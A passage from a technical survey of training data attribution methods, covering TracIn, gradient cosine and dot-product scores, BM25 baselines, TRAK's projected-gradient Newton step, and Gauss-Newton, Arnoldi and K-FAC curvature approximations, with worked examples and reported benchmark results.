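The first step moves the parameters to (0.2, 0.1) and the second to (1.4, −0.3). TracIn scores B above A, and the step on B did lower the query's loss more. TracIn overestimates both reductions because the query's loss flattens as it approaches its minimum.

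TracIn and leave-one-out retraining can give different results even when both are accurate. When a training image has a copy, its leave-one-out effect may be near zero, but TracIn can give both copies high scores. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn, since the copies together did affect the model. But TracIn also ignores how a training step on example z changes later steps, while methods that follow the whole training run include this effect.

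### Checkpoints, layers and storage

Computing TracIn exactly means replaying the whole training run for each new query. The practical version, TracInCP, uses k saved checkpoints instead:

score = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ(q)ᵀ gᵢ(z), summed over the checkpoints i

where gᵢ is the gradient at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that point in training. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, and it replaces the gradient at that visit with the gradient at the checkpoint.

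The TracInCP approximation removes one source of noise by evaluating every example at the same checkpoints, so identical examples get the same score. Under TracIn, they can get very different scores if they fall into different batches, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. In one of their experiments, the median loss of a group of similar images varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single epoch.

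Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients are tiny once training has converged. On the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did.

TracInCP needs a gradient at each checkpoint for every training example and every query. With nine checkpoints and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 450,000 training gradients. They don't depend on the query, so an engineer could compute them once and store them, but for a network with a million parameters they would fill 1.8 terabytes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes TracIn as needing less computation than influence functions but a lot of memory.

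Pruthi and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to multiply each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to, say, 1,000 numbers. The dot products of the compressed gradients match the original ones on average, and keeping more numbers reduces the noise. With 1,000 numbers per gradient, storage falls from 1.8 terabytes to 1.8 gigabytes, and ordinary nearest-neighbour software can search the stored gradients.

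The other remedy is to use only the last layer. A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs h by a matrix of weights. The gradient for those weights is the table of products of each input with each entry of δ, the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The dot product of two such gradients splits into two short ones:

g(q)ᵀ g(z) = (δ_q · δ_z) × (h_q · h_z)

The last layer of ResNet-50, a larger image network, has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so about two million weights, but the two short products need only 3,048 numbers per image. However, the score ignores the example's effect on earlier layers, and for text the choice of layer affects accuracy considerably.

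### Using only the final checkpoint

Many researchers save more computation by using only the last checkpoint. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, call this score GradDot. With one checkpoint, TracInCP is η · g(q)ᵀg(z). Replacing the Hessian in the influence function with the identity gives the same score up to a constant factor, so the two methods rank training examples identically.

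Isonuma and Titov reach the same result by considering a single step that makes the trained model forget z. If the step is gradient ascent on z's loss, the change in the query's loss is proportional to GradDot. If it is a Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, the change is the influence function.

GradDot lacks both the curvature correction of an influence function and the training history of TracIn. In the two-parameter example, the final model fits B exactly, so B's gradient is zero and GradDot scores it 0, even though the step on B produced about two thirds of the fall in the query's loss. An influence function at those parameters would also give B a score of 0, because it multiplies the same gradient. A's score becomes negative because the model now predicts too high a value for A, and another step on A would push the query's prediction further below its target.

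### Why large gradients dominate

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For one query at one checkpoint, the query's gradient is fixed, so a training example's rank depends on its own gradient's length and the cosine. An example with a very long gradient can outrank all the others even if its cosine is barely above zero.

The length of the gradient depends heavily on the loss. For a two-class classifier with logistic loss, the slope of the loss at the output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. That is 0.5 for an example the model is unsure of and 0.01 for one it labels with 99% confidence. If the rest of the gradient is the same, the confident example's score is a fiftieth as large. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Pruthi and colleagues saw the opposite effect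 in misclassified training examples, which had strong scores for many unrelated queries. They filtered out these examples before showing the top matches on ImageNet and on a set of encyclopedia articles.

### Mislabelled images

Large gradients help when the task is to find wrong labels. TracInCP computes an example's self-influence as the sum of its squared gradient norms, weighted by the learning rates. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss for much of the training run, so its gradients are large and it ranks high in self-influence.

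Pruthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, a small image network. They first trained a model on the correct data, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that this model considered most likely, which produces more realistic errors than random flips. TracInCP used the last layer at nine checkpoints. The first 20% of its ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The same share contained less than half for both influence functions and the representer point method, which expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Correcting the labels that TracInCP found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods. Weighting all checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate gave similar results.

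The influence functions in this comparison were at a disadvantage because they covered only the last layer and used only the final model. The Hessian of the whole network required too much computation. The final model had memorised most of the wrong labels, with 99.6% accuracy on the training data when the wrong labels are counted as correct. A memorised example has a low loss and a short gradient, but TracInCP also used checkpoints from before the model had memorised it. The result is good evidence that earlier checkpoints help to find wrong labels, but weak evidence about whether the curvature correction is useful.

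A second experiment, on MNIST, used all the parameters of the digit classifier. TracIn again found more of the wrong labels than influence functions, which relied on a randomised approximation of the inverse Hessian. The step-by-step version of TracIn did slightly better than the checkpoint version. Neither experiment included ranking by training loss as a baseline.

### Cosine normalisation

GradCos divides each gradient by its length, so the score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Isonuma and Titov relate it to a forgetting step with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales its steps, but the match is loose because Adam rescales each parameter separately.

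Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), computes the cosine between the training example's gradient and the query's at every checkpoint, then adds the results, weighted by the learning rates. Normalising the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking at a single checkpoint, but it matters in the sum, because otherwise the checkpoints where the query has a high loss would dominate. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried normalising each layer separately. In one of their networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for over half the length of the query's gradient.

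They showed the effect on a deliberately easy problem, training classifiers to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random, while those trained with them labelled every test zero as an airplane, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four methods tested (TracIn, TracInCP, influence functions and the representer point method) consistently put zeros among the five highest-scoring training images for a test zero. Influence functions even put frogs at the top. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. After normalisation, all four methods put zeros in the top five, and GAS separated the zeros from the photographs best.

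GAS did as well on text. It almost perfectly identified 50 examples that an attacker had planted among about 67,000 film-review snippets to change the classification of one phrase. Planted examples are a favourable test because the attacker designs them to strongly affect one query.

Cosine normalisation also discards the gradient's length, which matters because a longer gradient moves the parameters further, as Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge. In the two-parameter example, the cosine ranks A first, although B lowered the query's loss almost twice as much. A cosine doesn't estimate a change in loss, so there is no particular reason to expect the cosines of several examples to add up to the effect of removing them together. A gradient always has a cosine of 1 with itself, so GradCos gives every example the same self-influence and cannot rank suspected label errors.

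We therefore need experiments to tell whether normalisation helps. Hammoudeh and Lowd ran a removal test on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They chose queries that retrained models got wrong 10 to 20% of the time, removed the highest-scoring share of the training images, and retrained 20 models for each ranking. For influence functions, TracIn and TracInCP, removing the images chosen by the normalised version caused, on average, at least as many errors on the query as removing those chosen by the unnormalised version, at every share they tried. All the methods did better than random removal. Normalisation thus helped to find influential groups of images, at least for queries near the boundary between two classes, where a modest change to the model can flip the prediction.

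### Similarity without gradients

Representation similarity uses no gradients. It runs each training example and the query through the model, records the activations of one or more hidden layers, and compares them by dot product, cosine or distance. This takes one forward pass per example, and the activations of one layer usually fill a few kilobytes or less. For the last layer, the gradient product is (δ_q · δ_z) × (h_q · h_z), and a dot product of activations omits the first factor, which depends on the labels and the model's errors. A photograph of a cat therefore gets the same score whether its label is "cat" or "dog".

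BM25 ignores the model as well. It is a standard formula for text search, and researchers apply it to attribution by treating the query as the search text and the training documents as the collection. The score of a document is a sum over the words of the query, and each word contributes

rarity × count × (k + 1) ÷ (count + k × (1 − b + b × document length ÷ average length))

The count is the number of times the word occurs in the document, so absent words contribute nothing. The rarity is the logarithm of 1 plus the ratio of documents without the word to documents with it, with 0.5 added to both numbers in the ratio. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has a rarity of about 9.2, and a word found in half of them about 0.7. The constant k makes each further occurrence add less to the score, and b reduces the scores of long documents. With the common settings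 k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of average length multiplies the rarity by 1, two occurrences by about 1.4, and ten by about 2. In a document twice as long as average, one occurrence multiplies it by about 0.7.

BM25 produces the same ranking for every model trained on the same documents, so it cannot measure a document's influence on a particular model. This makes it a useful baseline for retrieval tests. If a method that needs billions of gradient entries retrieves no more relevant documents than BM25, the test provides no evidence that its gradients capture more than shared vocabulary. BM25 fails when a document makes the same point as the query in different words.

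### Early tests of dot products and cosines

The first broad comparison of these scores is by Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They used two image datasets, two of short texts and two of tables, with logistic regression and small neural networks, the largest of which had 2.2 million parameters. They were looking for scores that produce convincing explanations of the form "the model thinks this is a cat because of these similar cats", and they set three minimum requirements:

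- In the model randomisation test, they compared the scores from a trained model with those from a randomly initialised one. A high correlation means that the score barely depends on what the model has learned.
- In the identical class test, the highest-scoring training example had to belong to the class that the model predicted for the query.
- In the identical subclass test, they merged the classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to tell these apart. The highest-scoring example then had to come from the query's original class, which the model had never seen as a label.

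The last two columns give the share of queries that passed, averaged over all datasets and models.

| Score | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, cosine (GradCos) | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradients, dot product (GradDot) | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, cosine form | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
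| Last hidden layer, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last hidden layer, dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Raw inputs, cosine | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Each cosine similarity did much better than the corresponding dot product. Hanawa and colleagues recommended GradCos and traced the difference to gradient length. On CIFAR-10, GradDot and influence functions kept selecting the same few images with very long gradients, regardless of the query's class.

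GradCos scores almost perfectly on the identical class test in large part because the test checks for matching labels and gradients contain the label. The slope δ at a classifier's outputs is the list of predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the labelled class, so it is negative at the label and positive everywhere else. The product δ_q · δ_z therefore can't be negative for two examples with the same label, but it often is for two with different labels. The subclass test removes this advantage, and there GradCos leads the cosine of all hidden layers by only 0.015. On CIFAR-10, the hidden layers did better, by 0.71 to 0.54 on the largest network and 0.50 to 0.43 on a smaller one. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by topic, the cosine of the raw inputs scored 0.82 and GradCos 0.81 for the neural network, so similarity of wording was enough to match the gradients.

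Hanawa and colleagues did not retrain any models without the selected examples, so their results show whether those examples are plausible, not whether they influenced the model. With logistic regression on MNIST, the influence function selected an image of the right class for only 26% of queries, although Koh and Liang had found that influence estimates for this kind of model closely match the results of retraining.

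### What later tests changed

Retraining experiments from 2022 onwards support part of the 2020 results. Hammoudeh and Lowd's removal test confirmed that normalisation helps find influential images. TracIn itself fared worse than the mislabelling experiments had suggested. Datamodels clearly beat it in the removal test by Ilyas and colleagues, and its LDS in the TRAK paper was far below TRAK's.

Isonuma and Titov compared dot products and cosines on text in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on two mixtures, each made of four small question sets. To measure each training set's influence on a fifth set, they retrained the model without that training set. Some training sets shared the fifth set's task, some its answer format, some both and some neither. In both mixtures, GradCos ranked the four sets in the same order as retraining. GradDot and TracIn gave the highest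 score to the set with the same task but a different answer format, which retraining had ranked second. Each mixture had only four sets to rank, and ranking whole sets is much easier than ranking individual documents.

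## TRAK: projected gradients and a linearised model

Gradient products take little compute because they leave out the inverse Hessian. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) adds a version of it back, still using little compute. Park and colleagues first compress every gradient to a few thousand numbers, so the matrix they invert has a few thousand rows instead of millions. They then apply a 1981 formula for logistic regression, average the results over several models and set small scores to zero.

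### Linearising the log-odds

The 1981 formula needs a linear model, so TRAK starts by approximating the network with one. Let p be the probability that the network gives to an example's correct class. TRAK uses the log-odds as the output:

f = log(p / (1 − p))

Let p be the probability a classifier gives the correct class, and let f = log(p/(1 − p)). With many classes, f is the raw score of the correct class minus a smoothed maximum of the other raw scores, so it is close to the margin. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a two-class logistic regression where every example has the same label. TRAK can therefore treat a problem with 1,000 classes as a single logistic regression.

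The log-odds of a neural network are still a curved function of its parameters θ. TRAK replaces them with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + ∇f(θ*)ᵀ (θ − θ*)

where ∇f is the gradient of the log-odds. The approximate model is linear, and its inputs are these gradients instead of pixels or words.

The choice of output matters because the linear approximation is more accurate the closer the output is to linear in the parameters. Park and colleagues advise against linearising the loss, which is highly non-linear. Also, unlike the gradient of −log p, the gradient of the log-odds does not shrink towards zero as the model becomes confident of the query's label.

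### Why projection preserves inner products

The linear model has as many inputs as the network has parameters. To shrink it, TRAK draws a matrix P with one row per parameter and k columns, fills it with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and replaces each gradient by

φ(z) = Pᵀ ∇f(z)

which has only k entries. Park and colleagues used k = 4,000 for QNLI, a text classification task, 15,000 for ImageNet and 20,000 for CIFAR-10.

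For two gradients a and b, each column r of P contributes the product (r·a)(r·b) to the dot product of the compressed gradients. The entries of r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so on average the cross terms vanish and the product equals a·b. Adding up k columns gives k times a·b on average, and the relative error shrinks as k grows. For two perpendicular gradients, the typical error after dividing by k is 1/√k of the product of their lengths, or 1.6% for k = 4,000, regardless of the number of parameters. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples to keep all the pairwise products in a dataset accurate.

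The linear model's training depends on the gradients only through their inner products. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a training example z raises the query's log-odds at a rate of (1 − p) ∇f(z)·∇f(q), where p is the probability for z's correct class. If the projection preserves these products, the compressed model trains almost the same way as the original.

This argument covers training but not the inverse matrix in the next step. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that accurate inner products do not guarantee accurate influence scores, because inversion magnifies small errors. If a curvature of 0.01 is estimated as 0.005, its inverse doubles from 100 to 200.

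Storing the projection matrix can also be a problem. For a network with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, it would take up more than a terabyte. Park and colleagues wrote code that generates the matrix's entries as needed, without storing them. On their hardware, this made projection over 200 times faster than building the matrix in blocks.

### The Newton step and the factor 1 − p

For logistic regression, one Newton step gives a close estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Stack the compressed gradients of all n training examples as the rows of a matrix Φ. The estimated fall in the query's log-odds when example i goes is

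(1 − pᵢ) · φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

R is a diagonal matrix with the entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ is the example's leverage, the same quantity that Rubinstein and Hopkins use to correct influence estimates. Park and colleagues found that TRAK did no better with R or the denominator, so they dropped both:

score of example i = (1 − pᵢ) · φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ

A positive score means that the example helped, as in the removal convention.

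The factor 1 − pᵢ is the magnitude of the training loss's derivative with respect to the log-odds. It is close to zero when the model already fits the example well, so Hammoudeh and Lowd's low-loss penalty still applies to training examples in TRAK, though no longer to the query.

The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions that many examples share. Suppose three training examples have the compressed gradient (2, 0), a fourth has (0, 1), and the query has (1, 1). By dot product, each of the first three scores 2 and the fourth scores 1. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has 12 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by its inverse changes the scores to 2/12 (about 0.17) and 1. The fourth example now ranks first because no other example could replace it. If the model gives the first three a probability of 0.5 and the fourth 0.8, the final scores are 0.08 and 0.2. If the fourth had a probability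 of 0.99, its score would drop to 0.01 and it would rank last.

### How TRAK relates to the influence function

By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss on z is −(1 − p)∇f(z). If the query's loss is the negative log-odds, its gradient is −∇f(q). Apart from the constant 1/n, the influence function then becomes

(1 − p) · ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(z)

which has the same form as TRAK's score but a different matrix in the middle. The Hessian of the training loss is the average over the training examples of

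p(1 − p) ∇f ∇fᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²f

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-odds. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second, which is zero anyway for a linear model. TRAK with a single model is therefore an influence function that uses a Gauss-Newton matrix, computed from compressed gradients, with the weights p(1 − p) all set to 1. Deng and colleagues accordingly class TRAK as a variant of the influence function.

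The Gauss-Newton matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, because its curvature along any direction is a weighted sum of squares. But it has no inverse when there are more parameters than examples. TRAK solves this problem by projecting the gradients down to k dimensions, as long as k is smaller than the number of examples n, so it needs no damping.

### Averaging and thresholding

The score so far describes one trained model, and retraining with another random seed would change it. TRAK trains M models, each on a random subset of the training data, and combines them:

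score = (average of 1 − pᵢ) × (average of φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ)

Park and colleagues average the two factors separately, mainly for numerical stability. They train the models on subsets so that some models train on an image without its near-copy, which helps the scores handle duplicates. The average approximates the leave-one-out effect over many random subsets, which is very close to what the LDS rewards. Like the LDS, it can therefore overstate the effect of deleting a duplicated image from the full training set.

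The last step, soft-thresholding, assumes that each prediction depends on few training examples. It sets every score between −λ and λ to zero and moves the others towards zero by λ. With λ = 0.2, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a score of −0.1 becomes 0. Park and colleagues chose λ by its effect on the LDS, measured on models they had already trained. Soft-thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two tasks with two classes. For ImageNet they kept 1,000 non-zero scores per query, since each class has about 1,300 training images.

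### LDS results on four datasets

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with other methods on three image datasets and one text dataset. One of the image datasets, CIFAR-2, contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The text dataset, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences, and the model has to decide whether the sentence answers the question. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 pairs. To compute the LDS with 2,000 queries, they drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five models on each half and averaged their outputs.

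Each cell gives the LDS, then the number of models that the method used and its running time on one data-centre graphics processor.

| Dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5 models, 3 min) | 0.056 (100 models, 100 min) | n/a | 0.162 (1,000 models, 500 min) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.056 (20 models, 60 min) | 0.037 (1 model, 20,000 min) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) |
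| ImageNet | 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.008 (1 model, 76 min) | 0.037 (20 models, over 100,000 min) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.077 (1 model, 284 min) | 0.114 (1 model, 18,000 min) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) |

TRAK has the highest LDS in every row, by margins much larger than the sampling error. However, datamodels can overtake TRAK when they use more models. The datamodel values here come from limited computation, although the ImageNet value already took the equivalent of a year on a single processor.

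Park and colleagues computed influence functions for the last layer only, because with more layers LiSSA either diverged or ran out of memory. They also tested TRAK on the last layer alone, which makes it almost the same as their influence function. With 100 models, this restriction lowered TRAK's LDS from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Much of TRAK's lead over influence functions therefore comes from using all the layers and averaging over models, so the table is weak evidence against influence functions as such. The running times reported for influence functions are extrapolated from 50 to 100 queries.

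The LDS also doesn't show how loosely a method's individual scores agree with those of datamodels. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, using only training images with a non-zero datamodel weight. The correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, 0.19 for TRAK with 20, and between 0.00 and 0.03 for TracIn, influence functions and GAS. A method can therefore predict the outcomes of training on random halves of the data moderately well but still rank individual images only roughly.

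### Which parts of TRAK matter

Park and colleagues removed or restored parts of the formula on CIFAR-2, with k = 2,000 and no thresholding:

| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.499 |
| With the denominator 1 − hᵢ | 0.499 |
| With R and the denominator | 0.430 |
| Both factors averaged together, not separately | 0.416 |
| With R only | 0.403 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

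Without the inverse matrix, TRAK is a product of gradients, and its LDS falls to that of TracIn on the same dataset. Since nothing else changes, this is the clearest evidence so far that a curvature correction is useful in a neural network. Oddly, TRAK works better without R, even though the theory requires it.

As the projection dimension k grew, the LDS on CIFAR-2 rose and then fell, and the best k was higher when TRAK averaged more models. Park and colleagues suspect that a small k acts as regularisation, and the algebra supports this. The row φ(q)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ contains the weights that a linear regression on the compressed gradients would give to each training label when predicting the query. As k approaches the number of training examples, such a regression can fit any set of labels, including noise, and its weights become erratic.

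Other experiments tested two ways to save training time: stopping each run early and taking several checkpoints from each run. On CIFAR-10, with 100 models and k = 1,000, the LDS was 0.308 after 25 epochs of training, 0.293 after 15, 0.265 after ten (86% of the 25-epoch value), 0.204 after five and 0.100 after one. Taking several checkpoints from each run reduced the LDS even less. With k = 4,000 and 100 checkpoints in total, the LDS was 0.355 when every checkpoint came from a separate run, 0.350 with ten runs and 0.329 with five. This saves training time but not gradient computation, because TRAK still needs a gradient for every example at each of the 100 checkpoints.

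*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error of each approximation mathematically. The Newton step adds little error, but the error from linearisation can be as large as the true influence. Projection shrinks the scores unevenly. For a query identical to a training example, the score shrinks in proportion to k/d, where d is the number of parameters. For an unrelated query, it shrinks in proportion to √(k/d). The ratio of related to unrelated scores therefore also falls in proportion to √(k/d).

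Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK separates training examples with a large influence from those with a small one, but does not preserve their exact ranking. This is consistent with the weak correlation with datamodel weights. However, their main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, whereas the networks in the LDS table have far more.

Researchers have continued to use projection despite these errors. Sindlinger and colleagues also compress gradients by projection, and they estimate the curvature from the compressed gradients. For each block of weights, they replace the large random matrix with two small ones, one for each side of the gradient matrix. They compare examples by cosine similarity.

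### Does the result carry over from images to text?

TRAK outperforms the other low-compute methods on QNLI by about as much as it does on images. The ranking of the other methods varies by dataset. TracIn scores higher than influence functions on CIFAR-10 but lower on ImageNet, and their confidence intervals overlap on QNLI.

The QNLI comparison favours TRAK, which averaged ten models while TracIn and influence functions used one each. The last-layer experiment is some evidence that more models would not have let influence functions match TRAK, because the last-layer version reached only 0.195 even with 100 models. Park and colleagues report no similar test of TracIn on text. On CIFAR-10, where TRAK and TracIn both used 20 models, TRAK's score was almost five times as high.

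It would also be wrong to infer from 0.416 and 0.271 that TRAK is more accurate on text. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise in both tasks with training setups taken from the TRAK paper. They divided the variance between repeated runs on one subset by the variance between subsets. The median ratio was 3.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on QNLI. If v is this ratio and each subset's output is an average over R runs, noise reduces the expected correlation to

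correlation without noise ÷ √(1 + v/R)

With R = 5, as in the TRAK paper, noise lowers the score by 23% on CIFAR-10 and by 2% on QNLI. Correcting for this raises the scores for 100 models from 0.413 to about 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to about 0.60 on QNLI, which removes most of the difference between the two datasets. The correction is approximate, because the formula holds for Pearson's correlation and the ratio differs between queries.

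Retraining on QNLI is probably less noisy because every run starts from the same pretrained BERT, while the CIFAR-10 networks start from random parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the starting point was the larger source of noise. But the pretrained start limits the result, because the scores cover only the 50,000 fine-tuning pairs and not the pretraining text, which gave BERT most of its information about language.

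QNLI was easier to predict partly because its model has a single yes-or-no output, whereas a text generator produces a long series of words. Park and colleagues also raised the LDS by removing a function before BERT's final layer that flattens large outputs. The QNLI result is therefore good evidence about fine-tuned text classifiers but weak evidence about generated text. In their one test on a text generator, which used factual queries, TRAK was worse than BM25 at retrieving the labelled documents.

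### Removal tests on CLIP and CIFAR-10

CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. For each picture in a batch, the model has to pick the right caption, and for each caption the right picture. These are two classification problems, and TRAK uses the sum of their log-odds as the output.

Park and colleagues trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and chose 100 image–caption pairs as queries. For each query, they removed the 400 training pairs that a method ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. They measured how far the similarity between the query's image and caption fell, as a fraction of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all image–caption similarities. It fell by 0.36 when they removed the pairs TRAK ranked highest and by 0.11 when they removed the query's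 nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation. Removing TracIn's top-ranked pairs had no significant effect.

Someone inspecting the matches would not have predicted this result. For a photograph of giraffes, the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes. Many of TRAK's top matches showed other animals, but their captions shared the phrase "a couple of animals" with the query's caption. So a caption's wording can matter more than the picture's subject, at least for a model that learns from captions. Computing the scores required 100 trained models, which is a lot of compute on top of the test's many retrainings.

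TRAK with 100 models also did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models at finding a small set of CIFAR-10 images whose removal flips a prediction. Both tests delete images from the full training set, so TRAK's scores are useful outside the random halves that the LDS uses.

### TRAK with a single model

With one model, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 is 0.096. That is higher than the scores of the earlier gradient methods in the same comparison, but less than a fifth of TRAK's own LDS with 100 models.

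Vary and colleagues explain the effect of averaging with the formula they use for retraining noise. The expected LDS with M models is the limit for infinitely many models divided by √(1 + c/M), where c is the variance of the noise in one model's predictions divided by the variance of the signal. They tested this on CIFAR-10, QNLI and WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles they used to fine-tune the small text generator GPT-2. Forecasts from a few models came within 0.008 of the measured LDS of larger ensembles. Most methods needed only two sets of scores for the forecast, but single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five because its scores were so noisy.

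The formula also fits the older results on CIFAR-2. An LDS of 0.096 with one model and 0.516 with 100 implies that c is about 39, meaning that noise accounts for almost all the variance in a single model's predictions. With that c, the formula predicts an LDS of 0.205 for five models, close to the measured 0.203. The match may be partly luck, since the figures come from experiments with different settings. TRAK would need about 39 models to get within 30% of its limit.

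Training dozens of copies is easy for a CIFAR classifier and feasible for a fine-tuned BERT, but a large language model is usually trained only once. Its developers may have saved many checkpoints, and experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that checkpoints can replace some of the separate runs. Those experiments used at least five independent runs, so they don't show how well the checkpoints of a single run would do.

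## Cheaper approximations of curvature

TRAK does far worse without its inverse matrix, so some correction for curvature is worthwhile. But TRAK also needs many trained models, while the methods below need only one and differ in how much of that model's Hessian they keep. A useful test case is one linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a million rows and a million columns and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

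### The Gauss-Newton matrix

TRAK uses a version of the Gauss-Newton matrix for a single output, the log-odds. For a network with several outputs, let u be the raw outputs for one example, J the matrix of their slopes with respect to the parameters, and C the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

H = average of JᵀCJ + average of Σₖ rₖ ∇²uₖ

where rₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to output k. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters.

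The smallest network that shows the difference has two layers of one weight each and computes w₁w₂x. Suppose both weights are 1, the input is 1, the target is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error. The prediction is 1, so r = 0.5, and the two matrices are:

| | Entries on the diagonal | Entries off the diagonal | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| Gauss-Newton matrix | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 |

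G no longer has a negative eigenvalue, but one of its eigenvalues is zero, so it still needs damping before it can be inverted. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) follows the standard practice of inverting G + λI.

The second part is small when the network fits every example closely or when its outputs are nearly linear in the parameters. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) points out that reaching a minimum is not enough to make it small. For example, the mean of 1, 2 and 6 minimizes squared error because its errors of 2, 1 and −3 add up to zero, even though none of them is zero.

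Software can multiply G by a vector without constructing G, just as it can with H. A solver such as LiSSA or conjugate gradients takes the query's gradient and returns the corrected gradient, storing only a few vectors the length of the parameter list. The solver can still be slow even though G has no negative eigenvalues. In experiments on models that combine images and text, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that solutions with the raw Hessian were unstable and that the Gauss-Newton systems were still too hard to solve at the scale required. The experiments used EK-FAC instead, which needs no iterative solver.

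### Keeping only the steepest directions

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2022) uses the Arnoldi method to find the directions in which the Hessian curves most. The method starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, each time removing any part of the result that lies along earlier vectors. After 200 multiplications, it has 200 perpendicular directions and a 200-by-200 matrix that describes the Hessian's action on them. The eigenvectors of this small matrix give good approximations to the Hessian's most strongly curved directions.

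The method keeps some of these directions, say 50, and reduces every gradient to its 50 components along them. The score is then

Σ (query's component × training example's component ÷ eigenvalue)

summed over the 50 directions. After the first stage, a new query needs only one gradient and some short sums. The first stage is demanding, because it has to hold all 200 vectors. That takes 800 megabytes for the example layer and 800 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

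The Arnoldi method assumes that the steepest directions contain most of the influence, but this assumption can fail. The influence function divides each component by its eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01, it multiplies the components by 0.1, 1 and 100, so the flattest direction can easily dominate the score. The Arnoldi method discards that direction first. This makes the scores more stable, much as damping does, but it may also remove most of what the inverse Hessian contributes.

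### K-FAC on one linear layer

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps information about every direction but assumes the curvature has a simple structure. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and simplifies it twice.

The first simplification ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. In the two-weight network, this sets the off-diagonal entries to zero. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount barely changes the output, and the Gauss-Newton matrix correctly gives that direction a curvature of 0. The simplified matrix gives it a curvature of 1.

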